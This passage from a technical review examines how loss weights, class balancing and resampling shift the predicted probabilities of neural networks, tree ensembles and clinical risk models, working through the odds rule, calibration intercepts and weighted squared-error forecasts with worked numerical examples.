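Dumitrescu and colleagues say they recalibrate because a network trained with their weights overestimates extreme events "across the entire input space". The proof for outcome-dependent weights does not support this claim, because their weights depend on Xₜ, which the network receives as input, rather than on the future value Xₜ₊ₕ.

Reweighting by the current value adds more extremes to the joint distribution of current and future values, but it doesn't change the distribution of the future value given the current one. The network learns this conditional distribution, so their argument that it learns the reweighted distribution instead of the original one is true only of the joint distribution.

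The bubble process shows how much this matters. In this example, the shocks are Cauchy, ψ = 0.9, and the most extreme 5% of values count as extreme states. A climb continues from an extreme state with probability of about 0.9, so about 4.5% of all steps lead from one extreme state to another. Extreme states also make up 5% of the next values, so about 0.5% of all steps must lead from an ordinary state to an extreme one. Since 95% of states are ordinary, an ordinary state has, on average, about a 0.5% chance of being followed by an extreme one.

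With a weight of 20 on extreme current values, the best forecasts are still about 90% and 0.5%. Putting the weight on extreme future values instead would change them to 99.4% and 9.6%. People adapting the method can easily miss this distinction, because Dumitrescu and colleagues cite the weighting of Steininger and colleagues as a basis for their scheme, and that weighting does depend on the value to be predicted.

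A real network may still overpredict, since it may not reach the optimum. Limited flexibility seems the least likely cause here. In most of the simulations, the network has thousands of parameters and a single number as input, so it should have little trouble giving different forecasts for high and low prices. Stopping training early is a more plausible cause, because a network that has not yet learned to separate the states behaves somewhat like the model that gives one answer for all of them. In the Cauchy example, this would raise its forecast from 5% to 46%.

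Finite data could also contribute. A simulated path of 2,000 observations has about 100 extreme states under the 5% rule, and a smooth network can generalize from them to nearby ordinary states. The first version also adds random noise to the inputs during training, which introduces another, probably small, source of bias. The network receives a slightly altered price, while the weight depends on the original one. Near the limits, observations with the same altered price can therefore have different weights, with larger weights on those whose original price was more extreme.

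None of these causes should inflate forecasts everywhere. If a model predicts only whether an extreme event will occur and has a freely adjustable constant in its log-odds, then once training has converged, the weighted sum of its forecasts on the training data equals the weighted number of events. The constant model settled at 5% for the same reason. Forecasts that are too high for some inputs must therefore be offset by forecasts that are too low for others. For example, the model with one answer for all states overpredicts in ordinary states and underpredicts in extreme ones. The equality doesn't hold exactly for a network that predicts a whole density, so uniform overprediction there is unlikely but still possible.

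Peignon and colleagues come closest to measuring this directly. They simulated the simplest bubble process with ψ = 0.9 and looked at cases where the network's density had two peaks, one for continuation and one for a crash. They grouped these cases by predicted crash probability and counted how many crashes followed.

The crash rate was above the predicted interval in 17 of the 32 groups, inside it in 12 and below it in 3. The average crash rate was 25% in groups with a predicted probability of 10 to 20%, and 32% in groups with a predicted probability of 20 to 30%. A crash is a return to normal, so in these extreme states the network overestimated the probability of further extremes, even after recalibration.

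That is weak support for the claim of overestimation. Some groups were probably small, since one setting had only 101 two-peaked cases to divide, and there is no unweighted network for comparison. Some of the errors also look like noise. With α = 1.4 and a horizon of three steps, the theoretical crash probability is about 36% anywhere far out in the tail. The network's predictions varied widely around that value, but crashes followed 45% of the cases in the group with the lowest predictions and 41% in the group with the highest.

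Neither the main text of Dumitrescu and colleagues nor the online appendix to their first version compares networks trained with and without the weights. Their main results can't settle the question indirectly, because recalibration would remove much of any bias before the forecasts were scored. A simple test would be to train the same network on the Cauchy process with and without the weights and, before recalibration, compare each version's predicted chance of an extreme value in ordinary states with the exact chance.

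## What neural networks do with weights during training

The odds rule describes forecasts at the minimum of the weighted loss. Training may stop well short of that minimum, or the network may fit its training data so closely that the weights have little effect. In either case, a tail weight of 20 can multiply the odds by much less than 20.

### Networks that fit every label

A large network can often learn to predict the label of every training observation, even when the label is wrong. The cross-entropy of each observation then falls toward zero, and stays close to zero even when multiplied by a weight of 20. The weights therefore affect the course of training more than the final model.

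A small example shows how the effect fades. Suppose a model has one input x and computes the log-odds of a tail event as a × x + b. The tail event closest to the boundary is at x = 1, and the closest ordinary observation is at x = −1. Once a is large, these two observations dominate the loss, and with a weight of 20 on the tail event it is approximately

20 × e^(−(a + b)) + e^(−(a − b))

For any a, this is smallest when b is half the logarithm of 20, or about 1.5. The model's forecast then crosses 50% at x = −1.5/a, while without weights it would cross at x = 0. Training keeps lowering the loss by raising a. The weight moves the boundary 30% of the way from the midpoint toward the ordinary observation at a = 5, but only 3% at a = 50. As a grows without bound, the boundary approaches the midpoint, which is as far as possible from both observations. This is the maximum-margin solution, and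 it doesn't depend on the weights.

Training can take a very long time to approach the limit, because a grows only as the logarithm of the number of training steps. Going from a = 10 to a = 20 takes about 22,000 times as many steps as reaching a = 10.

Probabilities also behave differently from the boundary. At the midpoint the log-odds equal b, so the forecast there stays at 82% however long training lasts, compared with 50% without weights. As a grows, the model is uncertain about a narrower range of inputs, so fewer forecasts show the difference. Experiments that only count how many cases a network assigns to each class can miss this difference in probability.

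### Byrd and Lipton's experiments

The best-known experiments count how often a network predicts each class. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each. They tried 17 weightings, from 256 to 1 in favor of one class to 256 to 1 in favor of the other, and trained for 1,000 passes over the data. They repeated the training from nine random starting points for each weighting and recorded the share of test images that the network classified as dogs.

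This share depended strongly on the weights early in training, but by the end most weightings gave results indistinguishable from those of unweighted training. On a typical test image, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label, compared with 78% of the networks that differed only in their random initialization. The comparison slightly favors the weighted models because each was a majority vote of nine networks, but a large effect of the weights is still unlikely.

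Byrd and Lipton then changed one part of the training at a time:

| Change | Effect of the weights after long training |
|---|---|
| None | Almost none |
| L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters | Partly restored |
| Dropout, which switches off random units during training | Almost none |
| Residual network with batch normalization, which rescales values between layers | Still present |
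| The same network without batch normalization | Almost none |
| Wrong labels on 5% of the training images | Almost none |

L2 regularization partly restores the effect of the weights, but how much a weight of 20 counts then depends partly on the strength of the penalty, and nobody has a rule for choosing the penalty on that basis.

The weights also took a long time to lose their effect. In a second task, Byrd and Lipton trained the language model BERT to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. With the more extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 passes to settle. People usually train BERT for three or four passes on such a task, so the weights would still have mattered at that point. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the comparison on images from the same collection and also found an effect early in training.

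When Byrd and Lipton removed some of the images in one class, the network predicted the other class more often. Unlike the effect of loss weights, this effect lasted, and adding weights to compensate did not restore the balance. The maximum-margin solution explains the difference because it depends on which observations are in the data, not on how often each one counts. The effect of drawing the same rare events more often should therefore fade, as the effect of loss weights does.

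### Why the effect fades

In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved that if a straight boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent on a linear model approaches the same maximum-margin direction under any positive, bounded observation weights. The weights change only the speed of training, which is highest when the observations closest to the boundary have the largest weights.

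If the classes overlap, no boundary can classify every observation correctly. Xu and colleagues showed that the weights then determine a single finite solution on the overlapping part of the data, and that changing them causes a shift in the boundary there that further training does not undo. The odds rule describes this case. Their analysis also explains most of the results in Byrd and Lipton's table. The weights lose their effect only if the parameters can grow without limit. A strong L2 penalty or early stopping prevents that growth, but dropout does not.

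Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, trace the problem to cross-entropy loss, which falls exponentially as the score for the correct class rises. Multiplying this loss by 20 has the same effect as lowering the score by 3, which is negligible once scores are in the hundreds. They propose a loss that falls as a power of the score instead. If the loss is one divided by the score, multiplying it by 20 has the same effect as dividing the score by 20, which matters however large the score is.

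They tested this on images of cats and dogs, with ten times as many cats as dogs in training and equal numbers in the test. They trained every network until it fit all the training images. Weighting did little for accuracy with cross-entropy but improved it with the new loss. Stopping early improved the weighted networks with either loss. The new loss is not a log-likelihood, so the usual conversion from scores to probabilities doesn't apply. It therefore helps with classification but doesn't directly help estimate the chance of an event such as a flood.

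Weights can help a network learn the rare classes sooner, even when training ends at the same point with or without them. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* shows this with images of four handwritten digits, two with 100 training examples each and two with 10 each. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40, but the rare ones only by step 183. With inverse-frequency weights, it had improved on all four by about step 70.

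In the accompanying theory, which covers a simplified network trained with squared error, the slowest distinction takes about 4.4 times as long to learn as the fastest when classes are unweighted and split 19 to 1, as in the running example. Square-root weights reduce that ratio to about 1.2. The square root follows from the model, in which a class with 19 times the data learns √19 times as fast. Full inverse-frequency weights would overcorrect, making the network learn distinctions among rare classes first.

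### Why forecasting is different

A clear photograph of a cat has one correct label, so a network can correctly assign that label a probability near 100%, but two days with identical weather maps can have different outcomes. If the network cannot distinguish the 320 tail events in the running example's high-risk group from the other 680 observations, it has to give all 1,000 the same probability, and the odds rule applies in full.

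The weights still affect what the network learns when outcomes are noisy and something prevents the network from memorizing them, such as early stopping, strong regularization or a large amount of data relative to the network's size. Noise alone does not guarantee this. In Byrd and Lipton's experiment with wrong labels, the network memorized the 500 mislabeled images along with the rest, so it did not need to trade errors on some images against errors on others.

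Forecasters have good reason to prevent memorization. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied logistic regression with noisy outcomes and more parameters than observations in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*. They showed that the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow, provided training stops at the right time. Training to convergence instead makes the expected loss on new data infinite and leaves the probabilities wrong. The stopping time in the proof depends on the true model, so in practice people have to estimate when to stop from held-out data. Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021) proved a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer in *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent*.

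Both results concern unweighted training. But a weighted log-likelihood is equivalent to an ordinary one under shifted probabilities, so stopping training early, at the right time, should bring the forecasts close to those shifted probabilities. Early stopping would then limit memorization but preserve most of the inflation. Letting the network memorize the data to avoid the inflation would not help, since a network that forecasts near 0 or 100% for a 32% risk is useless.

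The training loss can suggest which situation a network is in. A calibrated model that forecasts 2% and 32% for the two groups has an average unweighted cross-entropy of about 0.15. If a network trained without weights has an unweighted training loss far below its loss on held-out data, it has probably begun to memorize.

The chest X-ray networks of Caplin and colleagues fit this account, since they followed the odds rule closely at weights of 9 and 99. They had 121 layers and could surely have memorized many of their images, but the loss on validation data, which the networks did not train on, determined when training stopped. Each image's forecast was also an average over 80 networks, which Caplin and colleagues think helps explain why the corrected probabilities were so well calibrated.

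*CheXNet* (2017), a pneumonia detector, used inverse-frequency weights in training and kept the version with the lowest validation loss. If the validation loss uses the same weights as the training loss, this procedure selects the network that best matches the inflated probabilities.

More recent clinical evidence is consistent with this but less precise. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) examined networks that combine several kinds of patient data. Giving patients with a condition extra weight in the loss reduced calibration error for those patients and increased it for patients without the condition. A general upward shift in predicted probabilities would produce this pattern, but the comparison doesn't show whether the shift was as large as expected from the weights.

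*Improving prediction of heavy rainfall in the Mediterranean with Neural Networks* (2025) describes a test of inverse-frequency loss weights in which the forecasters expected more false alarms. They accepted this because they considered missing heavy rain much more harmful to society.

### Bringing the weights in late

Deferred reweighting trains a network with an unweighted loss first and adds weights near the end. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019) introduced the schedule in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss* after finding that, before the learning rate was lowered, reweighting and resampling both produced worse features than ordinary training. This agrees with Kang and colleagues' finding that natural sampling gives the most useful features. On the long-tailed 10-class images, Cao and colleagues trained without weights until pass 160, then lowered the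 learning rate and switched to inverse-frequency weights.

The schedule cut the error of an ordinary cross-entropy network from 42.9% to 36.3% on 437,513 photographs of 8,142 species. Cao and colleagues also designed a loss with a wider margin for rare classes, and combining it with the schedule reduced the error to 32.0%. They did not measure calibration.

They note that the second stage "does not move the weights very far", meaning the network's parameters, because the learning rate is small by then. That suggests a smaller bias than training with weights throughout. The constant model shows how much the learning rate can matter. Suppose it has settled at 5% and then trains for 40 more passes in batches of 128, about 3,100 steps, with a weight of 20 on the tail and the weights rescaled to average 1. Ignoring the noise in the gradients, plain gradient descent gives these results:

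| Learning rate in the second stage | Final forecast | Factor by which the odds have risen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 51% | 20 |
| 0.001 | 16% | 3.6 |
| 0.0001 | 5.7% | 1.2 |

The effective weight is 20 in every row. A real network would probably shift faster, because many of its parameters can raise the same log-odds together, so a late start does not guarantee a small bias. The Adam optimizer would also give different figures. Zhong, Cui and colleagues (2021) report in *Improving Calibration for Long-Tailed Recognition* that networks are still miscalibrated when the features and the classifier are trained in separate stages.

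### Nominal and realized shift

The nominal shift is the factor by which the effective weight should raise the odds, and the realized shift is the factor by which the odds actually rise. In the middle row of the table, the nominal shift is 20 and the realized shift is 3.6.

Assuming that the two are equal can replace one error with another. Dividing the odds behind the 16% forecast by 20 gives a probability of about 1%. The true probability is 5%, so this correction turns a threefold overprediction into a fivefold underprediction.

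Larger networks may have a larger gap. Stromberg and colleagues cite earlier work which found that loss weights affect larger models less than smaller ones. Cao and colleagues' experiment with movie reviews also suggests a gap. They removed 90% of the negative reviews from the training data and measured the percentage of each kind that the network misclassified:

| Training | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
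|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2.9 | 70.8 |
| Class-balanced sampling | 7.1 | 45.9 |
| Inverse-frequency loss weights | 5.2 | 42.1 |
| Wider margins and deferred weights | 4.9 | 30.8 |

Inverse-frequency weights are supposed to give positive and negative reviews equal influence, yet the network's error rate was still eight times as high on negative reviews. One likely reason is that the network memorized the few negative reviews. Another is that Cao and colleagues rescaled the weights to average 1 within each batch, which weakens them when batches are small. Sampling avoids this problem but did no better, so the rescaling cannot be the whole explanation.

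Synthetic data can also make the realized shift differ from the nominal one. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) applied the standard correction for a known change in class frequency to tree-based models trained with SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of the rare class. The calibration error rose from 0.090 to 0.096 after the correction, because artificial examples change more than the class frequency.

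To estimate the realized shift, one adds the same constant to every predicted log-odds in held-out data with natural frequencies, and adjusts it until the average forecast equals the observed share of tail events. If the constant is −1.3, the network was overstating the odds by a factor of e^1.3, or about 3.7. With 100 tail events among 2,000 held-out observations, and true risks of 2% and 32% as in the running example, the standard error of that factor is about 11%.

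A single constant can correct the forecasts only if the network overstates the odds by the same factor at every level of risk. A network that has partly memorized its training data also tends to push its forecasts toward 0 and 100%, which no constant can undo, so calibration should be checked separately for low-risk and high-risk cases. Training a second network on the same schedule without reweighting also helps, because any miscalibration that both networks share must have another cause.

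## Measured overprediction in classifiers and risk models

In medical statistics, the calibration intercept is the constant that brings a model's average forecast into line with the observed share of events. It is 0 if the forecasts are right on average and negative if they are too high. The calibration slope is 1 if the forecasts are spread as widely as they should be, and below 1 if they lie too close to 0 and 100%. When the slope is near 1, the intercept directly measures how far training has shifted the log-odds.

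Most of the experiments make the two classes equal in size. By the odds rule, this multiplies the odds by the number of ordinary observations per rare one, so the intercept should be minus the logarithm of that number. For the running example, it would be −log 19, or −2.94.

### Logistic regression and standard machine learning

Logistic regression follows the rule closely. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) simulated 24 kinds of medical data, with 2,000 training sets of each kind and a test set of 100,000 cases. They balanced the training sets by undersampling (discarding ordinary cases at random), random oversampling or SMOTE, which adds artificial cases. Without balancing, the median intercepts were between −0.05 and 0.03.

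| Share of events | Intercept by the odds rule | Median intercepts after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |
| 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |

An intercept of −4.5 means that the model overstated the odds by a factor of 90. Balancing did not improve ranking, which van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured by the AUC, the chance that a model gives a random case with the event a higher forecast than a random case without it. The median AUC of the unbalanced models was never lower than that of the balanced models. Undersampling often reduced the AUC, which is unsurprising when it cuts 2,500 patients with a 1% event rate to about 25 with the event and 25 without.

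They also fitted models to real data on 3,369 women with ovarian or nearby tumors, 20% of them malignant. The intercept was about 0.06 without balancing and between −1.32 and −1.50 with it; the odds rule gives −1.44. A doctor who used one of the balanced models to refer women with at least a 30% risk of cancer would refer women whose actual risk was about 9% or higher. At that cutoff, the harm from unnecessary referrals outweighed the benefit of the cancers found, so referring nobody would have been better.

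Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, extended the test to support vector machines, random forests and three boosting or ensemble methods. They combined six algorithms, none of them a neural network, with four balancing methods and an untreated control, and ran the resulting 30 models on 18 kinds of simulated data. When events made up 20% or 2% of the data before balancing, nearly every model trained on balanced data overestimated risk. Two of the algorithms undersample internally, and at a 20% event share they had intercepts of about −1.3 even on untreated data, close to the −1.39 given by the odds rule.

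A random forest trained on randomly oversampled data was the exception and often stayed well calibrated. Carriero and colleagues do not explain why, but a likely reason is that the trees in a forest keep splitting until few different patients share a branch. Copies of one patient then end up together and have little effect on predictions for other patients. On real intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, however, with 976 patients for training and 33,122 for testing, this combination overestimated the risk of death, as did all the other balanced models.

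### Ten clinical data sets

The broadest evidence on real patients comes from *Tipping the Balance*, which covers ten clinical data sets with 605,842 patients. Developers of published risk models were invited to retrain them, changing only the class balance of the training data. Each model was trained once on the original data and three times on data balanced to 1:1, using random oversampling, undersampling and SMOTE in turn. The study covered 15 pairings of a model with a data set. The models ranged from logistic regression to neural networks, and events made up between 1.9% and 34.9% of the data.

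Ranking hardly changed. The median change in AUC was −0.002 for oversampling, −0.004 for undersampling and −0.01 for SMOTE. The area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of ranking, puts more emphasis on how many of the flagged patients have the event. The paper reports that it fell by 0.1 for both oversampling and undersampling, but the figures for the individual models imply a median fall of about 0.01, so the 0.1 is probably a misprint.

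The probabilities became clearly worse. The Brier score rose by between 0.029 and 0.080, depending on the method. For comparison, if an event occurs in 5% of cases, forecasting 5% every time scores 0.0475 and forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25.

The intercepts are more informative because the odds rule predicts them. The third column of the table gives the predicted intercepts, calculated from each data set's share of events.

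| Outcome and model | Events | Odds rule | Original data | Oversampled | Undersampled | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.05 |
| Raised ketones, logistic regression | 21.6% | −1.29 | −0.09 | −1.32 | −1.38 | −1.27 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −0.09 | −1.71 | −1.83 | −1.47 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.27 | −3.42 | −1.81 |
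| Undiagnosed diabetes, AutoGluon | 4.0% | −3.18 | 0.20 | −1.36 | −3.51 | −2.04 |
| Death within 48 hours, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.05 | −0.91 | −3.16 | −0.36 |
| Raised ketones, TabPFN | 21.6% | −1.29 | 0.07 | 0.61 | −1.31 | 0.02 |

The third row shows the study's only ordinary feedforward neural network, which estimated the chance that a person has diabetes from 35 survey answers and health indicators, using data on 253,680 American adults. Balancing multiplied its predicted odds by about 5.5 with oversampling, 6.2 with undersampling and 4.3 with SMOTE, compared with 6.2 under the rule. A person with a true risk of 5% would get a forecast of very roughly 20 to 25%.

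Balancing lowered the network's AUC from 0.83 to between 0.80 and 0.82 and raised its Brier score from 0.098 to between 0.160 and 0.183. Forecasting 13.9% for every adult would give a Brier score of 0.120, so the balanced networks did worse on this measure than a constant forecast, although they ranked people almost as well as before. This is one network on one data set, but it behaved as expected for a network with too much noisy data to memorize.

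Undersampling came close to the predicted intercept in every row. The other two methods fell far short of it in the last three rows, and for TabPFN, oversampling even made the forecasts too low on average. TabPFN is also a neural network, but its developers trained it in advance on millions of artificial tables, and it takes a new training table as input instead of adjusting its parameters to fit that table.

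The difference between the methods fits Byrd and Lipton's finding that removing observations has a lasting effect on a flexible network, while giving some of them more weight does not. The slopes also fit this finding. In those last three rows, oversampling lowered them to between 0.62 and 0.69, so the forecasts had become too extreme, which is typical of memorization. Oversampling was therefore still harmful, even though it shifted the intercept less.

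Model type alone does not determine the size of the shift. With oversampling on the same diabetes data, XGBoost shifted by the full amount, while AutoGluon, a program that combines many models, shifted by much less.

Three other data sets need more careful reading:

- For patients with sepsis, the intercepts after balancing are positive, at 2.53 to 2.54. The model seems to have treated survival, which is the common outcome, as the event. It therefore underestimated survival and overestimated death, by almost exactly the 2.53 that the rule gives.
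- For cardiovascular death, the model trained on the original data already had an intercept of −3.30 and a Brier score of 0.201, when a constant forecast would score about 0.03. Balancing changed little. Both facts would make sense if the original program already used inverse-frequency class weights, since those weights become equal once the data are balanced, but the paper gives no explanation.
- For weekly hypoglycemia, XGBoost's intercept moved only to about −1, against a predicted −2.24. The stated event share of 9.6% is hard to reconcile with the model's Brier score of 0.138 on the original data, because a constant forecast of 9.6% would score 0.087. An event share of about a quarter would explain both figures.

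The study tested only full balancing, but it suggests that a milder ratio such as 1:4 might distort the probabilities less. Under the odds rule, a 1:4 ratio in the running example multiplies the odds by 4.75, slightly more than a square-root weight would, and turns a 5% risk into 20%.

### Class weights in tree ensembles

The clinical studies changed the training data but not the loss. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* compares the two approaches, using random forests and gradient boosting on five public data sets. It measures expected calibration error by grouping the forecasts into ten bins of equal width, taking the gap between the mean forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin.

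| Data set | Rare class | No correction | Class weights | Oversampling | SMOTE | Undersampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pima | 34.9% | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.117 | 0.123 | 0.151 |
| credit-g | 30.0% | 0.093 | 0.096 | 0.109 | 0.100 | 0.181 |
| phoneme | 29.3% | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.079 |
| adult | 23.9% | 0.022 | 0.039 | 0.050 | 0.024 | 0.123 |
| yeast_ml8 | 1.4% | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.395 |
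| Average | | 0.052 | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.061 | 0.186 |

The paper attributes the harm to altering the training data rather than to rebalancing the loss, because class weights raised the average error only from 0.052 to 0.058. The paper's table only weakly supports this. Class weights and random oversampling aim at the same objective, and their average errors differ by 0.006, while undersampling gave clearly different results. Class weights also did worse than oversampling on the phoneme data, and they raised the error by more than 75% on the adult data.

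The choice of models probably explains why class weights did so little. The random forests had no limit on tree depth, so most branches ended with training cases of a single class. Increasing the weight of those cases doesn't change the branch's prediction, because the branch still contains only one class. Class weights do shift the predictions of neural networks that don't memorize their data. Caplin and colleagues applied only loss weights to their chest X-ray networks, and the forecasts shifted about as far as the odds rule predicts. The paper's advice to prefer class weights for calibrated probabilities should therefore not be extended to neural networks.

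The worst result was an error of 0.395 on yeast_ml8, which has only 34 rare cases, so undersampling left about 50 observations for training. In a follow-up experiment, a control random forest trained on a balanced random subsample of the same size had almost the same error, 0.397. The paper concludes that the error came more from the tiny training set than from undersampling itself.

But the control was balanced too, so it changed the sample size and the event share together and can't separate their effects. Simple arithmetic suggests that both changes were necessary. A sample of 50 with the natural share of 1.4% would contain fewer than one rare case on average. A model trained on it would forecast close to 0% for everyone, and its calibration error would be only about 0.014. A model that learns nothing from a balanced sample forecasts 50% for everyone, and its error is about 0.486. Balancing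 moves the starting forecast to 50%, and a tiny sample gives the model too little information to move away from it.

### Weighted losses in practice

Inverse-frequency loss weights are also common in forecasting, where published scores don't always show how the weights affect the predicted probabilities. Harris and Chen (2025), in *A Space-Time Transformer for Precipitation Nowcasting*, trained a neural network to predict the next four hours of rainfall from one hour of satellite images. They divided rainfall into 64 classes and weighted each class's cross-entropy by the inverse of the class's frequency. The network came first in the rainfall task of a 2025 forecasting competition.

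To test the weights, Harris and Chen calculated a CRPS for each rainfall class and averaged the scores, counting every class equally however rare it was. The weights reduced this average from 6.91 to 2.64 (lower is better) and raised an accuracy measure, averaged the same way, from 0.076 to 0.272. Without weights, the network was strongly biased toward predicting little or no rain, so the weights did make it more responsive to heavy rain.

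The equal average weights outcomes much as the training loss did, which makes it an improper score that inflated forecasts of heavy rain can improve. On the competition's ordinary CRPS, the weighted network scored 3.135. Harris and Chen give no CRPS for an unweighted version and do not compare forecast probabilities with observed frequencies. The network was clearly competitive, but it remains unknown whether the weights made its probabilities better or worse.

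Some risk models use much larger weights. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a systematic review, describes a model by Sanderson and colleagues that gave people who died by suicide a weight of 124/125 and everyone else 1/125. If such a model follows the odds rule, it forecasts a 50% risk for a person whose true risk is 0.8%. According to the review, the model's published calibration curves show the effect of the weights.

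Few studies publish such curves. Intharah and colleagues examined 71 empirical studies of SMOTE and related methods and found that none reported a measure of calibration. They also examined the full text of 110 randomly sampled papers that apply these methods to practical problems. Of these, 2 assessed calibration, and 46 resampled the test data as well. Inflated probabilities could look accurate on resampled test data, because the events there are as common as the model predicts.

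Intharah and colleagues searched the medical literature and identified 14 studies that compared calibration with and without oversampling. Nine found that oversampling made calibration worse, four found no harm and one had mixed results. Intharah and colleagues also ran a benchmark that paired 106 data sets with six learning methods. SMOTE made the Brier score worse in 470 of the 636 pairs.

### Sensitivity, cutoffs and ranking

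Researchers often have a practical reason to balance their data. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction for High Health Care Utilizers* used a diabetes registry to predict which patients would spend many days in hospital the following year. Models trained without oversampling had about the same AUC as those trained with random oversampling but classified almost every patient as a non-case, so the developers dropped them as useless.

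Equal AUCs suggest that the dropped models had ranked patients about as well and that their cutoff was too high. Under the odds rule, a 50% cutoff after 1:1 balancing is equivalent to a cutoff at the event share on the original data, which was 19.2% in the ovarian tumor study. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues compared the two approaches:

| Training data and cutoff | Cancers flagged | Benign tumors not flagged |
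|---|---|---|
| Original, 50% | about 30% | 96% |
| Original with a 19.2% cutoff, or balanced with a 50% cutoff | 69 to 75% | 74 to 78% |

Lowering the cutoff achieved about the same gain in sensitivity as balancing, and the probabilities stayed accurate.

Scores that depend on a cutoff can make balancing look much more useful than it is. A popular one is the G-mean, the square root of the product of two shares, the share of events that a model flags and the share of non-events that it does not flag. The calibrated model in the running example forecasts 2% or 32%, so at a 50% cutoff it flags nothing and has a G-mean of 0. Lowering the cutoff to 5% raises its G-mean to 0.77 without changing its forecasts.

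In Intharah and colleagues' benchmark, SMOTE improved the G-mean in 83.5% of the pairs but the AUC in only 49.7%, about what chance would give. For random forests and gradient boosting, they also tried choosing the cutoff on the training data without resampling, which beat SMOTE on the G-mean by a median of about 0.04.

Changing the cutoff can't change how a model ranks cases, so better ranking would be an argument for balancing. Some experiments find that balancing improves ranking. In simulations by Carriero and colleagues where 2% of cases were events, balancing raised the AUC of support vector machines from 0.71 to between 0.80 and 0.84, and that of random forests from 0.78 to between 0.80 and 0.82. Intharah and colleagues describe a benchmark by Kovács on 104 data sets in which SMOTE raised the average AUC of all four methods tested, including a small neural network. That benchmark included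 no strong ensemble methods or tuned cutoffs.

These gains occur mostly in methods that rank cases poorly without balancing. In the same simulations, balancing lowered the AUC of XGBoost from 0.82 to between 0.76 and 0.79, and no balanced model exceeded the 0.84 AUC of plain logistic regression on the original data. SMOTE also worsened the results of the strongest neural model in these comparisons, a recent version of TabPFN. Intharah and colleagues tested it on 38 tasks and found that SMOTE lowered its AUC by a median of 0.017 and raised its Brier score by 0.012. Without SMOTE, TabPFN ranked cases better than both random forests and gradient boosting.

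## Weighted training when the prediction is a magnitude

Many models predict a single number, such as the next day's rainfall, and train on squared error. Without weights, the best prediction is the mean of the outcomes that can follow a given input. Weighting by outcome moves the prediction toward the outcomes with the largest weights, so a model trained with extra weight on heavy rain tends to predict too much rain.

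### The weighted mean

Let E[· | x] stand for the average over all outcomes Y that can follow the input x, each counted by its true probability. If the model predicts m, and w is the weight of the outcome that occurs, then

expected loss = E[w × (Y − m)² | x]

Raising m slightly changes this loss at the rate 2 × (m × E[w | x] − E[w × Y | x]). At the minimum the rate is zero, which gives

best prediction = E[w × Y | x] / E[w | x]

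*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) derives this formula from a theorem that also covers other losses. As with probability forecasts, the best prediction is the one that would be best without weights for the reweighted distribution. Subtracting the true mean shows how large the bias is:

best prediction − true mean = Cov(w, Y | x) / E[w | x]

The covariance in the numerator is positive if larger outcomes tend to have larger weights. It is zero if the input determines the outcome, or if the weight depends only on the input. If unusually low outcomes also have large weights, they partly offset the effect of the high outcomes.

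Suppose a day has a 5% chance of 50 mm of rain and a 95% chance of 2 mm, so the true mean is 4.4 mm.

| Weight on heavy rain | Best prediction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 mm |
| 3 | 8.5 mm |
| 4.47 | 11.1 mm |
| 20 | 26.6 mm |
| 400 | 47.8 mm |

With a weight of 20, the predictions for 100 such days add up to 2,660 mm, but only about 440 mm would fall. Applying that weight twice gives a weight of 400, which puts the prediction close to the heaviest rain possible.

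With absolute error, the prediction changes more abruptly, because the best prediction is the median. The median is 2 mm both without weights and at a weight of 4.47. At a weight of 20, the reweighted probability of heavy rain is 51%, so the prediction jumps to 50 mm.

Some losses contain an implicit weight. Squared percentage error divides each squared error by the square of the outcome, which is the same as weighting it by 1/Y². In the rain example, this weight lowers the best prediction from 4.4 mm to 2.0 mm.

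### Sorting cases by outcome

People often justify weights with a chart that groups cases by their true outcome and shows the average error in each group. Models trained without weights usually underpredict in the highest groups, but so does the best forecast possible from the available inputs.

Suppose each outcome, measured as a deviation from the average, is the sum of a signal and noise, which are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. A forecaster who knows the signal minimizes expected squared error by predicting it. When the prediction is 3, the outcomes average 3, so the forecasts are unbiased. But when the outcome is 3, the predictions average only 1.5, because on average half of any deviation comes from noise.

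Lerch and colleagues conclude that sorting errors by forecast causes no problems, but that theory gives no guidance for interpreting errors sorted by outcome. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that sorting by outcome creates the forecaster's dilemma and can mislead evaluators into dismissing calibrated forecasts.

Weighting can remove the shortfall. In this example, full inverse-density weights double every prediction. The table shows the effect on the rest of the forecasts.

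| Weighting | Prediction | Average prediction when the outcome is 3 | Average outcome when the prediction is 3 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | signal | 1.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Square root of inverse density | 1.33 × signal | 2 | 2.25 | 1.11 |
| Full inverse density | 2 × signal | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |

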